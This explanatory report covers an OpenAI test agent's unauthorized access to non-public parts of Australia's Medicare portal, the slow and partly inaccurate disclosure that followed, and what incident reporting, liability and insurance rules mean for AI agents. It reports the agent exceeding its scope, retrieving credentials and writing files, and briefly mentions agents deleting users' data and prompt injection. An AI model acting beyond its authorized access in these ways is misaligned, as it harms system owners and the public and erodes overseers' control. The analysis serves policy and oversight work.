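In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that one task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published statistics, but it went outside its authorized scope and accessed non-public parts of Medicare's statistics portal. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics,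 and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

The dates below come mainly from government emails that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days after the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
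| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the incident and another four to report it, by emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public. The agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email and several days to take the portal offline. Someone with worse intentions could have found the same weakness during those 88 days.

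The first report was also wrong about credentials. OpenAI's email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed any, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the incident and its response. The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* quotes the company as listing credentials among what the model retrieved.

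Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had delayed reporting because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and now believed it should report even partial information. He agreed that the access "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things their users hadn't intended.

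KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also reports from the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and had told the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is only one case, and the company was under intense public pressure at the time.

### Who notices when an agent leaves its scope

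Services Australia could see what reached its server, but only OpenAI knew what the agent had been told to do. The company running an agent is therefore usually best placed to notice when the agent exceeds its scope, but it also has the most to lose from disclosing this.

Fortune (2026) describes a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had targeted a wiki in another incident. Unnamed employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes OpenAI as saying the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour.

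Checking is also expensive. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said its review covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that the review goes back to November 2025. A retailer with three engineers can't run a similar review, so it would need its supplier to keep records and flag unusual behaviour.

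In November, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident but didn't publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that one recommendation is for the government to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting, and another is to protect people who disclose incidents and near misses. The government also plans to create a safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that don't notify it quickly.

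If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of recording the incident, Services Australia would have heard by about 15 August, 26 days sooner, but the 54 days before that would have been the same. A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident can reward companies that don't look for incidents, so the law also needs to require monitoring.

Criminal penalties could create the same incentive, because a company that fears prosecution has less reason to search its records unless prompt reporting gives it some protection. The review suggested an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. OpenAI won't face criminal penalties for the Medicare incident. Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety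 standards and criminal penalties*.

### Incident reporting in five sectors

Existing reporting systems cover different kinds of harm. The table gives one important system for each sector, taken from either EU or US rules.

| Sector | Who must report | To whom | How soon | Who can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (EU) | Pilots, controllers, engineers and their organisations | Usually the employer, then the authority | Within 72 hours at each step | Authorities across the EU, and the public in summaries |
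| Medical devices (US) | Manufacturers | FDA | 30 days, or five working days for the most urgent cases | Anyone, through a public database |
| Insurance (EU) | Insurers, about major IT incidents | Financial supervisor | Four hours after classing it as major, and at most 24 hours after noticing it | Mainly supervisors |
| Retail (US) | Makers, importers and sellers, about dangerous products | Consumer Product Safety Commission | 24 hours | The public, mainly through recalls |
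| Defence (US) | Contractors, about cyber incidents | Defence department | 72 hours | Mainly cleared officials and contractors |

Aviation has the best arrangements for learning from near misses. EU law protects staff who report honest mistakes. In the US, pilots and mechanics can report voluntarily to NASA, which removes names before publishing. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported to NASA within ten days. If a mechanic reported that an AI agent had copied an engine part's age incorrectly, this system could warn other airlines before anyone flew with an overdue part.

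US hospitals must report deaths involving a medical device to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. This rule applies only to devices, so in practice it doesn't cover Doctronic's system while the FDA isn't regulating it as one.

The incident-reporting rules for insurers in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) would cover a serious outage of a claims agent, but probably not an agent that had no technical fault and wrongly refused 500 claims. DORA handles incomplete first reports well. The insurer must send a fuller report within 72 hours of the initial notice and a final one about a month later, so supervisors expect corrections.

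Retail has the widest gap in incident reporting. Retailers must report dangerous products, such as a kettle that could electrocute someone, but they have no general duty to report an agent that buys the wrong product for 100,000 people. If the agent exposes personal data, EU privacy law usually requires a report within 72 hours. Otherwise, card companies may be the first to notice the problem, through a wave of disputed payments.

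US military personnel must also report suspected violations of the laws of war up the chain of command. A report might therefore identify an officer who approved a wrong target without mentioning that the officer acted on an agent's advice. Other armed forces using the same model would be unlikely to learn of the agent's role.

The AI Act also requires AI developers to report incidents, but its rules for high-risk systems have the same postponed dates. Developers of the largest general-purpose models already have to report "without undue delay". The code of practice that OpenAI and most other leading developers signed sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Fortune reported that the European Commission had confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI.

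Fortune also wrote that no US law required disclosure of such incidents. California has required large developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, normally within 15 days. But its definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the Medicare incident probably wouldn't have qualified.

### What these reports leave out

Suppose a model update causes agents to confuse days and months, so that they read 3 December as 12 March. An airline's agent misdates an inspection, an insurer's agent rejects a claim as late, and a clinic's agent books a scan for the wrong month. The aviation authority might get a report of one strange error while the other two go unreported, and nobody would realise that all three agents ran on the same model.

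To make that connection, investigators would need each report to include the model and its version, the agent's instructions, the tools it could use, every tool call it made, and whether a person had approved the action. Most existing forms were designed for aircraft, pacemakers or servers and lack fields for some of this information. The company running the agent may not have all of it either, because suppliers can change a model without announcing it.

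It is also hard to judge risk from incident reports without knowing how many actions the agents took. An agent that makes ten wrong payments in 1,000 is probably unreliable, but one that makes ten in ten million may have a lower error rate than the staff it replaced.

Blocked actions are another useful source of information that companies rarely have to share. If separate software stops a refund agent from exceeding its £50 limit, no harm occurs and the company usually has nothing to report. But if the number of blocked attempts rises from two a month to 300, something has changed, and other companies using the same model would benefit from knowing.

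Public databases fill some of the gap. The AI Incident Database lists the Medicare case as incident 1707. These databases depend largely on press coverage, so they are much more likely to include an incident involving a government website than a wrongly refused AUD 250 claim for spoiled food.

### Liability when an agent makes a mistake

A customer harmed by an agent usually has the clearest case against the company she dealt with. The best-known early ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which concerned a chatbot rather than an agent. Jake Moffatt booked flights after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, although another page of the same website contradicted this.

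Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia called this a remarkable submission and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply even more easily to an agent that issued the wrong refund itself.

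Since January 2026, a Californian law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault.

Cases about systems that act on a company's behalf are fewer and less settled. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him and others. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was legally an agent of the employers, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The ruling suggests that a software supplier can share responsibility for decisions its customers delegate to it, but it didn't establish that discrimination had occurred. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity suggests that responsibility may lie with the user instead, since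 it treated the shopping agent as the customer's tool, though only for the purposes of a hacking law.

The most useful case for thinking about a bad purchase by an AI agent is *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), from Singapore. After a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, B2C2's trading program sold at roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. The court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program, because the program only did what he had written. A court would struggle to apply this reasoning to a language model, because the developers can't list in advance what the model will do, and the customer may have given it only a one-sentence instruction.

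The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products sold after that date. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. It would therefore help a patient injured by a wrong prescription but not a shopper who paid too much. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

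A shop that compensates a customer may not recover the money from its software supplier. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. If a shop pays £2,000 a month for an agent that causes £4.5 million in losses, such a cap would limit its claim to £24,000. The shop would then turn to its insurer for the rest.

### Insurance against an agent's mistakes

Most ordinary liability policies don't mention AI, so they may cover harm from an agent by default. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest one excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover, which applies to claims from almost any use of AI.

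Insurers can choose whether to add an exclusion, so its existence doesn't show how many customers have it. But a company that starts using agents should check its policies, because one could cover a customer's broken leg caused by an agent while another excludes bad advice from the same agent.

Other insurers see a new market. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering cover for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected, through insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. For example, a policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, wrote AIUC-1, a standard for agents that covers areas such as security, reliability and accountability. It arranges insurance for companies that meet the standard.

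Tying tests to insurance has an advantage over ordinary certification, because an insurer loses money if the tests are too easy. But the start-up can only sell insurance to companies that pass, which gives it a reason to make the tests easier. It also has less reason to keep them strict if it transfers most of the risk to other insurers.

Insurers normally set prices from years of claims, but few such records exist for agents. If an insurer covers 1,000 agents for a year and pays no claims, the annual failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, using the rule of three at 95% confidence. If each failure led to a £1 million payout, the expected annual loss per agent could be between almost nothing and £3,000. Many of those agents will also be running on a new model by the end of the year, so the claims record may no longer apply to them.

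An insurer can be much surer about losses when ordinary software limits them. If an agent can pay out at most £10,000 a day and the shop using it checks its accounts weekly, the shop can lose about £70,000 before anyone notices. Companies with tight limits therefore have a good case for cheaper cover.

Independent failures are relatively easy to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies for £1 million each, and each has a 0.1% chance of a claim in a year. It expects ten claims and £10 million in payouts. EU insurers must generally hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the claims are independent, a year that bad would have about 19 claims, or £19 million in payouts.

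Now suppose the companies all depend on one model. Each year has a 1% chance of a fault that produces 1,000 claims, and otherwise there are none. The average is still ten claims a year, but the insurer needs about £1 billion to survive the worst year in 200. It could charge enough to cover the average loss and still go bankrupt. To avoid this, it would have to limit how many customers rely on the same model, cap its total payout for one fault, or exclude such faults from cover.

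### When several sectors depend on one model

Outages at a shared supplier have already disrupted many customers at once. On 11 December 2024, a software deployment at OpenAI disrupted ChatGPT and the API that other companies' software uses for more than four hours, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) records a worldwide outage in July 2026, and Cyber Daily's *OpenAI outage impacts logins, ChatGPT and APIs* (2026) reports another in August.

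The most serious example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, didn't involve an AI model. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment and some banks had trouble serving customers. An outage is at least obvious to everyone. If an agent stops working, an insurer can send the agent's claims to staff, assuming it still has enough people who know how to handle them.

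Simultaneous wrong decisions would be harder to notice, and the evidence for them is thinner. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) summarises press reports that the same model deleted several developers' files or databases. The summary is machine-written, and the cases all come from software development, so they don't show one fault spreading across sectors. A model update that causes agents in hospitals, insurers and airlines to start misreading dates on the same day is still hypothetical.

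Experiments suggest the scenario is plausible even with different suppliers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they picked at random among three wrong answers, they would agree 33% of the time. Buying a second model as a check therefore helps less than its accuracy would suggest, although it still protects against an outage at the first supplier.

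Prompt injection could also spread across sectors, because an attacker who finds wording that works on a popular model could put it in an insurance claim, a product page and a supplier's invoice. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

Financial regulators have been concerned for several years about the risks of many firms using the same models. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, named dependence on a few suppliers and similar behaviour in markets among AI's main risks to the financial system. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge risks in the same way. Both bodies were describing possible risks and had no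 example of AI causing a financial crisis.

DORA gives EU supervisors some means of tracking this. Banks and insurers must keep a register of their technology suppliers, and supervisors can directly oversee the suppliers the financial system depends on most. The first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the largest cloud providers but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. DORA doesn't require retailers or hospitals to keep a register. A hospital that buys a scheduling agent from a small software company may not know whose model the agent runs on.
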